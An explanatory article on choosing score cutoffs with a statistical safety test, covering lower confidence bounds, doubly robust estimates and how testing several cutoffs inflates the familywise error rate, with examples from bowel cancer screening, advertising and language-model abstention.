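# Choosing a score cutoff with a safety test: the cost of testing several cutoffs and how to control the error

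## Score cutoffs, the current policy and the safety test

A score cutoff is the lowest score at which a system acts on a case. Hospitals, advertisers and software companies compute a score for each case, such as a risk of disease or a predicted benefit, and act when the score is at least some cutoff c. This rule is called a cutoff policy, and a lower c means acting on more cases. Since the score usually exists already, moving the cutoff is often the easiest change to make to such a system, and the practical problem is how much evidence to require before moving it. Statisticians and machine learning researchers call this problem safe policy improvement.

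Bowel cancer screening in England uses a score cutoff. Every two years, people aged 50 to 74 post a stool sample to a laboratory, which measures the blood in it. Anyone with a result above the cutoff is invited for further tests, which can include a colonoscopy (an examination of the lining of the large bowel). In early 2026 the health service began lowering the cutoff from 120 micrograms of blood per gram to 80. According to NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026), this will mean 35% more screening colonoscopies and could catch around 600 more cancers early each year. About 3 in 100 participants will need further tests, up from 2. The case for the change rested on a pilot at eight screening services and a modelling study from the University of Sheffield, which the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented*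 (2026) summarises. Neither statistically tested the new cutoff against the old one.

*Quantitative faecal immunochemical testing to guide colorectal cancer pathway referral*, guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), sets a much lower cutoff of 10 micrograms for patients who already have symptoms. An economic model suggested that higher cutoffs would be more cost effective, but NICE recommended 10 because there was too little evidence for the model's assumptions about how doctors would follow up people below a higher cutoff. A safety test works in roughly the same way, since a promising estimate alone is not enough to change the cutoff.

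In advertising, the score may be a predicted click rate or the estimated effect of an ad on the person who sees it. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024), a paper on testing changes to cutoffs, gives both as common uses. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that wants to text the users whom a message would keep as customers, without running up its delivery costs. The paper points out that effects in such experiments tend to be small relative to the noise. A new policy can therefore look better than the old one by luck alone.

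Language models can use the same kind of rule to withhold answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen3-14B answer factual questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The user sees the answer if this probability is above the cutoff c, and otherwise sees "IDK", for "I don't know". A correct answer earns 1 − c points, a wrong one loses c, and a withheld one scores zero. With c = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85. If an answer is right with probability p, showing it has an expected score of p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c, which is better than withholding it exactly when p is above c. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) had proposed the same incentive on another scale in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, with one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't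 know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake when the stated confidence level is t.

The results of Terven and colleagues show why even a sensible-looking cutoff policy is worth testing. On the TriviaQA question set, they compared a trained selector with a simpler filter that used the original model's own confidence. The selector showed 30.9% of answers, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and the error rate among the answers shown was 14.5% instead of 23.0%. On a second set, NQ-Open, the same selector scored worse than a system that never answers. The researchers had calibrated its probabilities on TriviaQA and did not recalibrate them for NQ-Open.

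### Policy value and gain

The policy now in force is the baseline policy, and c0 is its cutoff. The baseline can be an ordinary cutoff like 120 micrograms, but it can also be an extreme: c0 = ∞ means treating nobody and c0 = −∞ means treating everyone, where "treating" stands for whatever the action is. The value of a policy, V(c), is the average outcome if that policy decided every case in the population. The gain of a candidate cutoff is the difference

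τ(c) = V(c) − V(c0).

Changing the cutoff affects only the cases whose scores lie between the old and new cutoffs. When England lowers its cutoff from 120 to 80 micrograms, nothing changes for a participant with a result of 30 or 300. The gain from lowering the cutoff is therefore the share of cases between the two cutoffs times the average effect of treatment on those cases. If a new cutoff brings in 10% of the population and treatment improves their outcomes by 0.2 on average, the gain is 0.02. For a cutoff above c0, the sign flips because the people in between lose treatment.

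When the baseline treats nobody, the gain is the share of people treated times the average effect among them. *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (2022) plots this product against the share treated and calls the result the prioritization curve. The Qini curve, which *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) discusses, also shows the cumulative benefit as the treated share grows. Both papers use such curves to judge how well a score ranks people. Choosing a cutoff is a narrower task, since the score is given and the only decision is which point on the curve to pick.

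If the outcome counted only cancers found, a lower screening cutoff would almost never do worse than a higher one, because an extra colonoscopy never makes a cancer harder to find. The lower cutoff can do worse if the outcome also includes a penalty for the burden of the extra colonoscopies, like the penalty for mistakes in the scoring rule for language models.

Estimating the gain requires data on both treated and untreated people at the scores in question, because each person's outcome is visible only under the treatment that person received. Whether such data exist depends on the propensity, the probability that a case received the treatment when the data were collected. In a randomised trial the experimenter sets the propensity, often to one half, so there are comparable people in both groups. Data from a cutoff policy already in operation are much less helpful. *Safe Policy Learning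 under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2022) studies a Colombian student loan programme in which a test score alone settled eligibility within each region. Nobody below a region's cutoff was eligible, so the region's own data could not show how eligibility would affect people with those scores. The paper therefore borrows information from regions with other cutoffs, under an assumption about how outcomes differ between regions, and then looks for the cutoffs with the best worst-case gain over the existing ones.

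### The safety test

Data yield an estimate of the gain, τ̂(c), and a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. Subtracting some number of standard errors from the estimate gives a lower confidence bound:

L(c) = τ̂(c) − z × (standard error of τ̂(c)).

The critical value, z, makes the bound L(c) low enough that it exceeds the true gain with probability at most γ, the error limit. A common choice for γ is 5%. The safety test is to adopt the candidate only if L(c) is above zero.

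Suppose the candidate is worse than the baseline, so τ(c) is negative. If L(c) is above zero, it is also above τ(c), and the bound has failed. A valid bound fails with probability at most γ, so a worse candidate passes with probability at most γ.

This covers one candidate. The definition of a safe procedure covers everything that happens between the data and the decision, including any search among cutoffs. A procedure takes in the data, the error limit, a list of candidates and the baseline, and returns a single cutoff ĉ, which may be c0 itself. Cho and colleagues call it asymptotically safe if

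lim (n → ∞) sup over P of Pr[ V(ĉ) < V(c0) ] ≤ γ,

where n is the number of cases and P runs over every way of generating the data that the assumptions allow. Put in words, with enough data the procedure ends up with a policy worse than the baseline at most a fraction γ of the time, whatever the truth happens to be. The values V(c) are fixed numbers that nobody knows. What varies is ĉ, because another sample could have led to another choice. And since the limit has to hold for the worst P, it has to hold when none of the candidates is any good.

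A stricter version requires the inequality to hold at every sample size, not only in the limit. Cho and colleagues define both versions in their work on text messages, and note that bounds with the stricter guarantee are often too conservative in practice. They also extend the definition to several outcomes. Each protected outcome may fall by at most a tolerated proportion, which can be zero, and the probability that any of them falls further must stay within the error limit. With one outcome and no tolerated loss, this is the ordinary definition.

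*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an earlier formulation for reinforcement learning, where a policy makes a sequence of decisions, and tests its method on data from a digital marketing campaign. It defines an algorithm as safe if the probability of returning a policy below some performance level is at most δ, the paper's symbol for the error limit. The user sets that level as a number, whereas Cho and colleagues compare with the baseline policy, whose value is usually uncertain too. Thomas and colleagues also distinguish a safe algorithm from a safe policy. Calling a policy safe expresses a degree of confidence in it given the data, and another data set might not support the same confidence.

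### Falling back on the baseline

If no candidate passes, the procedure returns c0 and nothing changes. Thomas and colleagues have their algorithm output "No Solution Found" in that case. A language model can fall back on silence, as in the method of Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, which withholds every answer when the data certify no cutoff. (Their target is a limit on the error rate among the answers shown, rather than a gain over an existing policy.)

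The fallback makes the procedure cautious, because it keeps the current policy when the evidence is weak, the data are noisy or the sample is small. Under the formal definition, returning c0 is never an error, since V(c0) is not lower than itself. A procedure that ignores the data and always returns c0 is therefore safe at any γ, but it is useless because it can never improve on the current policy.

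A procedure can fail by adopting a worse policy or by missing a better one. The error limit applies only to the first failure. The usual measure of the second is the pass rate, which is how often the procedure adopts a new policy, and it is informative when better policies exist. The fallback can also apply to only some people. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets a policy defer to a safe default only for people for whom the near-best policies give different decisions.

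Both failures occur in the simulations of Cho and colleagues. In one simulation, the treatment did slight harm on average at every score, so the best policy was to treat nobody. Choosing the cutoff with the largest estimated gain, without a test, led to a worse policy more than 80% of the time. In other simulations, at least half of the candidates were better than the baseline, but a procedure with a very conservative lower bound adopted none of them.

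Lowering γ protects against the first failure and makes the second more common. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the baseline is, and the bowel screening figures suggest that keeping the baseline can do harm. The UK National Screening Committee recommended a more sensitive test in 2018, and England expects to finish the change by March 2028. The Sheffield model predicts 867 fewer deaths a year once the lower cutoff has been in use for 25 years. As far as the committee's account shows, no safety test caused the delay (it mentions the need to recruit staff), but a test that wrongly kept the old cutoff would do the same kind of harm.

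The familywise error rate of testing several candidates is the probability that at least one passes when it should not. It can be higher than the error rate of a single test. In Thomas and colleagues' example with two policies, it can be as high as 2δ.

### A trial with five candidate cutoffs

This example uses an invented randomised trial with 10,000 test cases, half of them treated. The test cases are people whose data played no part in building the score or choosing the candidate policies. The noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, so an average gain of 0.02 per person across the whole population is a fiftieth of a standard deviation. The baseline policy treats nobody, and the five candidate policies treat the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of people by score.

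| Share treated (p) | Estimated gain | Standard error | Estimate ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.014 | 0.0063 | 2.21 |
| 20% | 0.020 | 0.0089 | 2.24 |
| 30% | 0.021 | 0.0110 | 1.92 |
| 40% | 0.017 | 0.0126 | 1.34 |
| 50% | 0.010 | 0.0141 | 0.71 |

The standard errors are 2√(p/n) with n = 10,000, and they grow with p because the estimate includes more people's outcomes. The candidates also overlap, because the people in the top 10% receive treatment under all five.

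All five estimates are positive. Dividing each gain by the share treated gives the estimated effect per treated person, which falls from 0.14 in the top 10% to 0.02 in the top half. The score seems to rank the people who benefit most at the top, and treating each further tenth beyond the top 30% lowers the estimated gain.

Treating 30% has the largest estimated gain, but the evidence for a gain is stronger at 20% and 10%. The estimate for 30% is 1.92 standard errors above zero, compared with 2.24 for 20% and 2.21 for 10%. Going from 20% to 30% adds 0.001 to the estimated gain and about 0.002 to the standard error. The extra gain comes entirely from the roughly 1,000 people between the two cutoffs. By the same formula, its standard error is 0.0063, about six times the extra gain, so a second trial could easily reverse the order of the 20% and 30% estimates.

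## Building a lower bound for one cutoff fixed in advance

The simplest safety test checks a single candidate cutoff, fixed before anyone looks at the test data. The test turns each case into a number, averages the numbers to estimate the gain, and subtracts a margin for error. For each case it uses the covariates X (the facts on record before the decision), the score S, the treatment A (1 for treated, 0 for untreated) and the outcome Y.

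### Estimating the gain

Each case has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it, and only one of them ever becomes visible. If the new cutoff c is below the old one, the gain is

τ(c) = E[ 1{c ≤ S < c0} × (Y(1) − Y(0)) ],

where E is the average over the population and 1{...} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Cases outside this range add exactly zero, however extreme their outcomes. If the new cutoff is higher, the range runs from c0 up to c and the formula takes a minus sign.

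The inverse-propensity estimate makes up for the missing outcomes by weighting the visible ones. If a quarter of similar cases received the treatment, each treated case stands for four. Writing e(X) for the propensity, a case between the cutoffs contributes

A × Y / e(X) − (1 − A) × Y / (1 − e(X)),

and every other case contributes zero. The estimate τ̂(c) is the average over all n cases, zeros included. It is right on average because, among cases with the same covariates, a share e(X) received the treatment. The first term therefore averages e(X) × E[Y(1) | X] / e(X), which is just E[Y(1) | X], and the second works the same way for Y(0).

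This estimate is noisy. In a trial that treats half the people, a treated person with an outcome of 10 contributes 20 and an untreated person with the same outcome contributes −20. If everyone's outcome is near 10, the contributions are all near 20 or −20, even when the treatment has almost no effect.

The doubly robust estimate removes much of this noise by predicting the outcomes first. Let μ1(X) and μ0(X) be predictions with and without treatment, from a regression or a machine learning model. A case between the cutoffs now contributes

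μ1(X) − μ0(X) + A × (Y − μ1(X)) / e(X) − (1 − A) × (Y − μ0(X)) / (1 − e(X)).

The first two terms are the predicted effect, and the others correct it using the observed outcome. The weights now multiply only the prediction errors, so a treated person with a weight of 2, an outcome of 11 and a prediction of 10 contributes the predicted effect plus 2, instead of 22. In the first simulated setting of Cho and colleagues, two covariates account for about 93% of the variance in outcomes. Their design implies that the doubly robust contributions have about 36% of the variance of the inverse-propensity ones, so the inverse-propensity estimate would need nearly three times as many cases for the same precision.

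The estimator is called "doubly robust" because its bias depends on the error in the predictions multiplied by the error in the propensities, so the bias vanishes if either is correct. In a randomised trial the propensities are known, so bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. When both are estimated, Cho and colleagues require the product of the two errors to shrink faster than 1/√n. Under their conditions, no estimator in a broad class has a smaller variance in large samples.

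A model fitted on the same cases it predicts can overfit their outcomes, which makes the prediction errors, and therefore the standard error, too small. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the test data into, say, five parts and predicting the outcomes in each part with a model fitted on the other four.

The standard error is the standard deviation of the n contributions divided by √n. In the invented trial with 10,000 test cases, the propensity is one half and the noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. For a case between the cutoffs, the correction is plus or minus twice the noise, so its variance is 4. Only a share p of cases lie there and the rest contribute zero, so the variance over all cases is about 4p. Differences in the treatment effect add a negligible amount when effects are around 0.1. The standard error is therefore about √(4p/n) = 2√(p/n).

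With γ = 5%, the usual critical value from the normal distribution is 1.645. If the researchers had fixed the 20% candidate in advance, its lower bound would have been 0.020 − 1.645 × 0.0089, or about 0.005, and it would have passed. If they had fixed the 40% candidate instead, the bound would have been 0.017 − 1.645 × 0.0126, or about −0.004, and they would have kept the baseline.

### Assumptions behind the estimate

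Cho and colleagues assume no interference between cases, meaning that each case's outcome depends only on its own treatment. Bowel screening could break this assumption. If a lower cutoff fills the colonoscopy clinics, people with very high results may wait longer, even though their results lie outside the range between the cutoffs.

Treatment must also be independent of the potential outcomes, given the covariates. Randomisation guarantees this, but it may not hold in hospital records, because doctors may treat the patients who look sickest to them, and how a patient looks may not be recorded. Adding more patients does not remove any resulting bias, and the standard error does not reflect it.

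The propensity has to stay away from 0 and 1, at least for scores between the cutoffs. Many scoring systems do not meet this condition because they follow a fixed rule, as the Colombian loan programme did. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai, 2025) studies another such case, the risk scores that help American judges decide whom to release before trial. Learning about a different rule in that setting requires extrapolation.

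Sometimes propensities exist but people outside the system cannot see them. In Best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N responses to a prompt and the one with the highest score is selected. A company that reaches the model only through an API cannot look up how likely each response was. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a response's rank is enough to calculate its weight. If a share F of the model's responses score below it, and ties are negligible, the weight is N × F^(N−1). With N = 4, a response at the 90th percentile gets a weight of about 2.9 and a median one gets 0.5. The researchers use these weights in a doubly robust estimate, compute lower bounds on the improvement over N = 1, and keep N = 1 if no bound is positive. This caution seems justified, because on a set of school maths problems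 the score kept rising with N while accuracy peaked and then fell.

Finally, enough cases must lie between the cutoffs. If only 0.2% of 10,000 test cases are in that range, the estimate depends on 20 people. Cho and colleagues state this condition formally by requiring the share of cases between the cutoffs to stay above zero as the sample grows.

### Comparing with the baseline instead of a fixed target

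A safety test could instead put a lower bound on the candidate's own value, V(c), and compare it with a fixed number, as Thomas and colleagues do. In their experiments, the number was an estimate of the initial policy's performance, which they treated as exact.

That can raise the error rate a good deal. Suppose the candidate and the baseline are equally good, and two independent samples give estimates of their values with the same standard error. The candidate passes if its estimate beats the baseline's by 1.645 of these standard errors. But the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, so the candidate passes about 12% of the time instead of 5%. A bound on the difference τ(c) accounts for the uncertainty about both policies.

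Bounding the difference is also usually more precise, because the cases that both policies treat alike cancel. In the invented trial, the standard error of a policy's own value is at least √(2/n), or 0.014, however small the change in cutoff. The standard error of the gain is 0.009 for a change that affects 20% of people and 0.002 for one that affects 1%. Sawarni and colleagues also bound the difference from the baseline. A fixed target makes sense when the number really is fixed, for example by a contract.

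### How much to subtract

Hoeffding's inequality assumes very little about the shape of the data. If every contribution lies within a range of width R, the test subtracts

R × √( ln(1/γ) / (2n) ),

and for independent cases the guarantee holds at every sample size. Bounds of this kind are called concentration inequalities. The price is that Hoeffding's formula ignores how much the data actually vary. For values between 0 and 1, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out, it amounts to assuming a variance of 1/4, the largest possible.

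Small propensities make R large because they produce large weights, which widen the range. *CASP* (2026), a paper on two-stage recommender systems, gives a bound that grows in proportion to 1 + 1/ν², where ν is the smallest propensity at either stage. If ν is 0.1, that factor is 101.

Empirical Bernstein bounds use the standard deviation in the data, σ̂, and charge separately for the range. In the version that Cho and colleagues use in their work on text messages, the subtraction for one policy and one outcome is

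σ̂ × √( 2 ln(3/(2γ)) / n ) + 3R × ln(3/(2γ)) / n.

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows. Thomas and colleagues use a related bound that also caps very large values. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound stays valid. However, their version requires contributions that are never negative, and contributions to a gain are often negative.

The normal bound uses the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent contributions is approximately normal. When γ is 5%, the bound is the observed average minus 1.645 standard errors. The t-test uses a slightly larger critical value because the standard deviation is estimated, but with thousands of cases the two bounds are almost identical.

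The bootstrap approximates the distribution of the estimate by resampling. A computer draws n cases from the data with replacement, recomputes the estimate, repeats this perhaps 2,000 times, and takes the bound from the low end of the results. Thomas and colleagues use a variant called BCa, which corrects for bias and skewness.

Suppose a trial has 10,000 test cases, half of them treated, and a yes/no outcome that is "yes" half the time. A new cutoff changes the treatment of 20% of people. The inverse-propensity contributions lie between −2 and 2, and the standard error of their mean is 0.0063.

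| Bound (γ = 5%) | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, all 10,000 cases | 0.049 |
| Hoeffding, only the 2,000 cases between the cutoffs | 0.022 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.021 |
| Normal or t-test | 0.010 |

Restricting Hoeffding to the cases between the cutoffs helps because its formula takes no account of the 8,000 zeros. For a pass or fail decision this is legitimate when the cutoff goes down, since the gain then has the same sign as the average effect among the people in between. (The table multiplies the result by 0.2 to put it on the same scale.)

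The gap was wider in Cho and colleagues' experiments. Their outcomes were normally distributed and therefore unbounded, so they used a form of Hoeffding's bound with a scale constant in place of the range. With a constant of 66, the bound subtracts 66 × √(2 ln(1/γ)/n) from the estimated gain, which is about 1.65 for γ = 0.05 and 9,600 test cases. The best possible gain in their first simulated setting is 0.5, so even the best cutoff would almost never pass. Reducing the subtraction to 0.5 would take about 104,000 test cases. For data from a French trial of job counselling, the constant was 5.6, and the subtraction is 0.097 with 20,000 test cases. To pass, a cutoff would need an estimated gain of more than 9.7 percentage points in the share of the whole population finding work.

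Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, give two reasons why such bounds are loose, and both apply here. First, the bound uses a scale of 66, although the inverse-propensity contributions for the best cutoff in that first setting have a standard deviation of about 26. Second, it uses a multiplier of √(2 ln 20) = 2.45 instead of 1.645. Removing both excesses reduces the subtraction from 1.65 to 0.44. Using the doubly robust estimate as well reduces it to about 0.27, which gives the best cutoff a good chance of passing.

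### Exact or large-sample guarantees

Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds keep the error rate at or below γ for any sample size. The normal bound, the t-test and the bootstrap guarantee this only as the sample size n goes to infinity. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes a bootstrap bound's error rate as approximately the allowed rate, whereas a concentration inequality keeps it at or below that rate.

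How much this matters depends on the data. Thomas and colleagues ran simulations with a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail like that of many weighted outcomes. They drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values, computed a 95% lower bound on the mean, and counted how often the bound exceeded the true mean over 100,000 trials. The concentration bound never exceeded it. The t-test bound exceeded it less than 5% of the time in small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while the bootstrap bound stayed near 5% at all sample sizes.

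The t-test was cautious there because the long tail was at the top. Samples that include a few huge values have a high average, but also a high standard error, which pulls the lower bound back down. With a long lower tail the effect reverses, and the bound is too high too often. Gains can have a long lower tail. If 95% of cases received the treatment, each untreated case contributes −20 times its outcome to the inverse-propensity estimate, so when outcomes are positive these contributions are large and negative. Thomas and colleagues warn that both the t-test and the bootstrap can exceed the error limit, and they call procedures that use them "semi-safe".

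Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro (2019), in *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*, built 2,400 intervals for policy values from 40 public datasets where the true values were known. Normal intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 91.2% of the time. Much more conservative intervals, based on the binomial distribution, contained it 99.6% of the time. The paper's own method, empirical likelihood, considers many ways of reweighting the data, including some that put weight on an extreme case that may not have occurred yet, and keeps every policy value that remains plausible. Its intervals contained the true value 97.5% of the time, and the binomial intervals were typically 2.89 times as wide as these. Like the normal intervals, empirical likelihood has a guarantee only for large samples.

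The 91.2% coverage is below the target, but a safety test uses only the lower end of the interval. The rewards were between 0 and 1 and the weights were positive, so any long tail in the weighted rewards was on the high side. Most of the intervals that missed the true value were therefore probably too low, which would not make the test accept a worse policy.

The best argument for exact bounds is that harm can be rare. Suppose a treatment helps slightly in 999 cases out of 1,000 and does enough damage in the other one to be harmful on average. A sample of 500 treated cases contains no damaged case about 61% of the time. The estimate then looks good and the standard error is small, so the policy may well pass a test based on a normal bound. The bootstrap doesn't help because it only redraws cases that are in the data. An exact bound's range R has to include the possible damage, even if the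 sample contains no damaged case.

However, the analyst has to supply R, or a scale constant like 66. This is easy for a yes/no outcome with known propensities. But an outcome such as hospital costs has no natural maximum, and if the number supplied is too small, the exact guarantee no longer holds. Thomas and colleagues note that their guarantees also assume the future will resemble the past. If it does not, the resulting error may be larger than the error from treating the average as normal.

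Exact bounds also miss more improvements. On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley, the concentration bound never allowed a change with 50 recorded runs, though it did with 900. The bootstrap could certify improvements with as few as 50. In these experiments, no bound led to errors in more than 0.6% of cases, against a limit of 5%. This is fairly weak evidence of safety, because an error is possible only when the candidate policy is worse, and many of the candidates were probably real improvements.

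Cho and colleagues ran a harder check by simulating a treatment that does harm at every score. With 12,000 cases, their procedures based on the normal bound and on the t-test stayed within the error limit for every γ they tried between 0.01 and 0.2. The simulated noise was normal, though, so this check did not test long tails.

The normal bound seems the better choice when there are thousands of cases between the cutoffs, propensities are moderate and there are no rare disasters. It needs a much smaller margin than an exact bound, and there is little evidence that it lets through too many worse policies under those conditions. With a few dozen cases, or a treatment that could occasionally do great damage, an exact bound is worth the wider margin. The bootstrap is also unreliable with small samples. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) reports intervals that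 were too narrow with 10 recorded episodes, and recommends using the method with more than 50.

Some newer bounds hold at every sample size and also approach the normal width as the sample grows. *Efficient Concentration with Gaussian Approximation* (2022) gives such bounds for data with a known range, and Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada give them for unbounded data, given a known scale constant or a known limit on certain moments. At n = 1,000, Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada's intervals were about 0.77 times as wide as the older exact ones when the true standard deviation was half the supplied scale, and 0.63 times when it was a quarter. A 95% normal interval would be 0.36 and 0.18 times as wide as the older ones, respectively, so at that sample size most of the gap between the exact and normal widths remains.

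## Why trying several cutoffs raises the error rate

With a 5% error limit, a worse cutoff passes the safety test at most 5% of the time if the analyst chose the cutoff before seeing the test data. Most analysts consider several cutoffs, like the five in the invented trial, and often pick among them using the same data as the test. The error rate then depends on how they pick.

### Three ways to pick a cutoff

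Some analysts skip the test and adopt the cutoff with the largest estimated gain, if that estimate is positive. In the invented trial, they would treat the top 30%.

Others compute the ordinary lower bound, with a critical value of 1.645, for every candidate cutoff and adopt one whose bound is above zero. The policies that treat the top 10, 20 and 30% would all pass this test. Cho and colleagues call this practice "hypothesis fishing" and warn that it raises the error rate far above the limit.

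Suppose an analyst first chooses the candidate that is the most standard errors above zero, then tests only that one. The error rate is exactly the same as if the analyst had tested all the candidates, even though there is only one test, because the chosen candidate passes whenever any of them would have passed.

Choosing the candidate with the largest estimated gain instead lowers the error rate very little. Suppose the two candidates are treating the top 25% and treating the top 50%, and the treatment does a tiny amount of harm at every score, so that any pass is an error. At least one candidate passes about 8.0% of the time, and the one with the larger estimated gain passes about 7.4% of the time. A critical value of 1.645 gives a 5% error rate only if the choice of candidate is independent of the noise in the test data. Picking the largest estimate favours candidates whose estimates were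 raised by that noise.

### The ceiling and the independent case

The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If each of k worse candidates passes with probability at most γ, the familywise error rate is therefore at most

kγ.

For five candidates and a 5% limit, this ceiling is 25%. For two candidates, it is twice the limit, written as 2δ in an example by Thomas and colleagues, who add that a realistic search covers many more than two policies. The error rate reaches the ceiling only if no two worse candidates ever pass in the same sample.

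If the tests are independent, all k of them avoid an error with probability (1 − γ)^k, so the familywise error rate is

1 − (1 − γ)^k.

If five independent tests each have a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%. It rises to 40.1% for ten tests and 64.2% for twenty. For a few tests, this chance is close to its upper limit of 5% times the number of tests. It falls further below that limit as the number grows, because it becomes more common for two or more tests to err at once.

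Both formulas assume that every candidate is worse than the baseline. If three of the five are better, only the other two can pass wrongly, and the upper bound on the error rate drops to 10%. But nobody knows beforehand which candidates are better, so a safe procedure has to allow for the full kγ.

### Cutoffs on the same side of the baseline share cases

Tests of several cutoffs are usually far from independent. In the invented trial, the policy that treats the top 20% also treats everyone in the top 10%, so a lucky result in the top 10% raises the estimates for both cutoffs.

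The size of the correlation follows from splitting the larger group in two. Let p1 and p2 be the shares of people whose treatment two cutoffs change, with the smaller group inside the larger one. The estimated gain for the larger group is the estimated gain for the smaller group plus a contribution from the people in between. Those are different people, so with no true effect their contribution is unrelated to the first estimate. The covariance of the two estimates is therefore just the variance of the smaller group's estimate, which is 4p1/n in the invented trial. Dividing by the two standard errors, 2√(p1/n) and 2√(p2/n), gives

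correlation = √(p1/p2).

The correlation between the estimates for the top 10% and the top 20% is 0.71. It is 0.89 for the top 40% and 50%, and 0.45 for the top 10% and 50%. True effects of the size in this example hardly change these correlations.

Positive correlation lowers the familywise error rate because the errors tend to occur in the same samples. Two independent tests at 5% have a familywise error rate of 9.8%, compared with 8.0% for two nested cutoffs where p1 is half of p2. For the top 29% and the top 30%, the correlation is 0.98 and the familywise error rate is below 6%. Adding a cutoff right next to an existing one therefore raises the familywise error rate only slightly.

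Cutoffs on opposite sides of the baseline affect different people. In the English bowel screening programme, raising the cutoff from 120 to 160 micrograms would affect only people who score between 120 and 160, while lowering it to 80 would affect only those between 80 and 120. Nobody contributes to both estimates, so they are nearly uncorrelated, and testing both cutoffs raises the error rate almost as much as running two separate trials. With five equally spaced candidates, the familywise error rate is about 17% if three are on one side of the baseline and two on the other, and about 13% if all five are on the same side.

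The formula √(p1/p2) also assumes equal noise at all scores. Graf, Wassmer and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of testing procedures for confirmatory subpopulation analyses*, examined what happens in clinical trials when this assumption fails. When a score predicts outcomes, those outcomes often vary more in some groups than in others. The correlation is then the square root of the smaller group's share of the total noise variance, not of its share of the people.

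Suppose the outcome is yes/no and good predictions have removed the average differences between people. If 50% of the people in the top tenth have a "yes" and 10% of those in the next tenth do, the noise variances are 0.25 and 0.09. The correlation between the top 10% and the top 20% is then √(0.25/0.34), or 0.86, rather than the 0.71 given by √(p1/p2). If the two tenths swap places, the correlation falls to 0.51 and the familywise error rate moves towards that of independent tests, so an analyst who relied on √(p1/p2) would underestimate the error rate. Estimating the correlation from the data, as Cho and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

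### The match with repeated looks at a trial

Clinical trials have had almost the same problem for decades. Researchers often check the results several times while patients are still joining, and each check adds a chance that the treatment will look better than it is. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed the investigators of 40 cancer trials, and 33 of them had analysed results before the trial ended.

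Each look at a growing trial includes all the earlier patients plus some new ones. Lowering a cutoff also adds new people to those already included, but in order of score instead of arrival date. If there is no true effect and the noise is equal, the order doesn't affect the calculation. SISCER's *Lecture 4* (2023), from a University of Washington course on clinical trials, gives the correlation between looks at fractions s and t of the data as √(s/t), and the same formula applies to nested cutoffs. Five cutoffs that change the treatment of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of people therefore have the same familywise error rate as five equally spaced looks at a trial.

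Pocock's table gives an error rate of 14% for five looks, 19% for ten and 25% for twenty. These rates are for two-sided tests at the 5% level, which can find a false loss as well as a false gain. For one-sided tests at the 5% level, like the safety test, the error rate for five looks is about 13%.

| Cutoffs tested at 5%, one-sided | Ceiling (kγ) | Independent tests | Nested, equally spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
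| 2 | 10% | 9.8% | 8% |
| 3 | 15% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 25% | 22.6% | 13% |
| 10 | 50% | 40.1% | 17% |

The overlap between groups removes a large part of the inflation, especially when there are many cutoffs. Even so, testing the five candidates in the invented trial gives a familywise error rate more than two and a half times the intended limit.

"Equally spaced" refers to the share of people affected, not to the score itself. Uneven spacing can raise the error rate further. SISCER gives the example of a trial with one look after 10 observations and another after 10,000. The two results are nearly independent because the first 10 people have little effect on the second result. The same would be true of two cutoffs if one changed treatment for 0.05% of people and the other for 50%.

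### Searching every possible cutoff

An analyst could try every score in the data as a cutoff instead of listing a few candidates. The error rate keeps rising as the grid becomes finer, even though neighbouring cutoffs give almost identical estimates. In Pocock's table, it is 37% for 100 equally spaced looks, 53% for 1,000, and 100% for infinitely many.

Cutoffs very near the baseline cause the problem. As a cutoff approaches the baseline, the group whose treatment changes becomes smaller, and both the estimated gain and its standard error shrink towards zero. Their ratio, however, does not converge. When one group is a hundredth the size of another, the correlation between their ratios is only √(1/100), or 0.1. Groups of 50%, 0.5%, 0.005% and so on therefore give an endless series of nearly independent tests. For any critical value, one of these tests will eventually exceed it, so the largest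 ratio, called the standardised maximum, grows without limit.

In real data, the smallest possible group is one person, so the maximum is always finite. But a normal bound based on a handful of people is unreliable. Requiring a minimum group size deals with both problems. For example, the analyst might consider only cutoffs that change the treatment of at least 5% of people.

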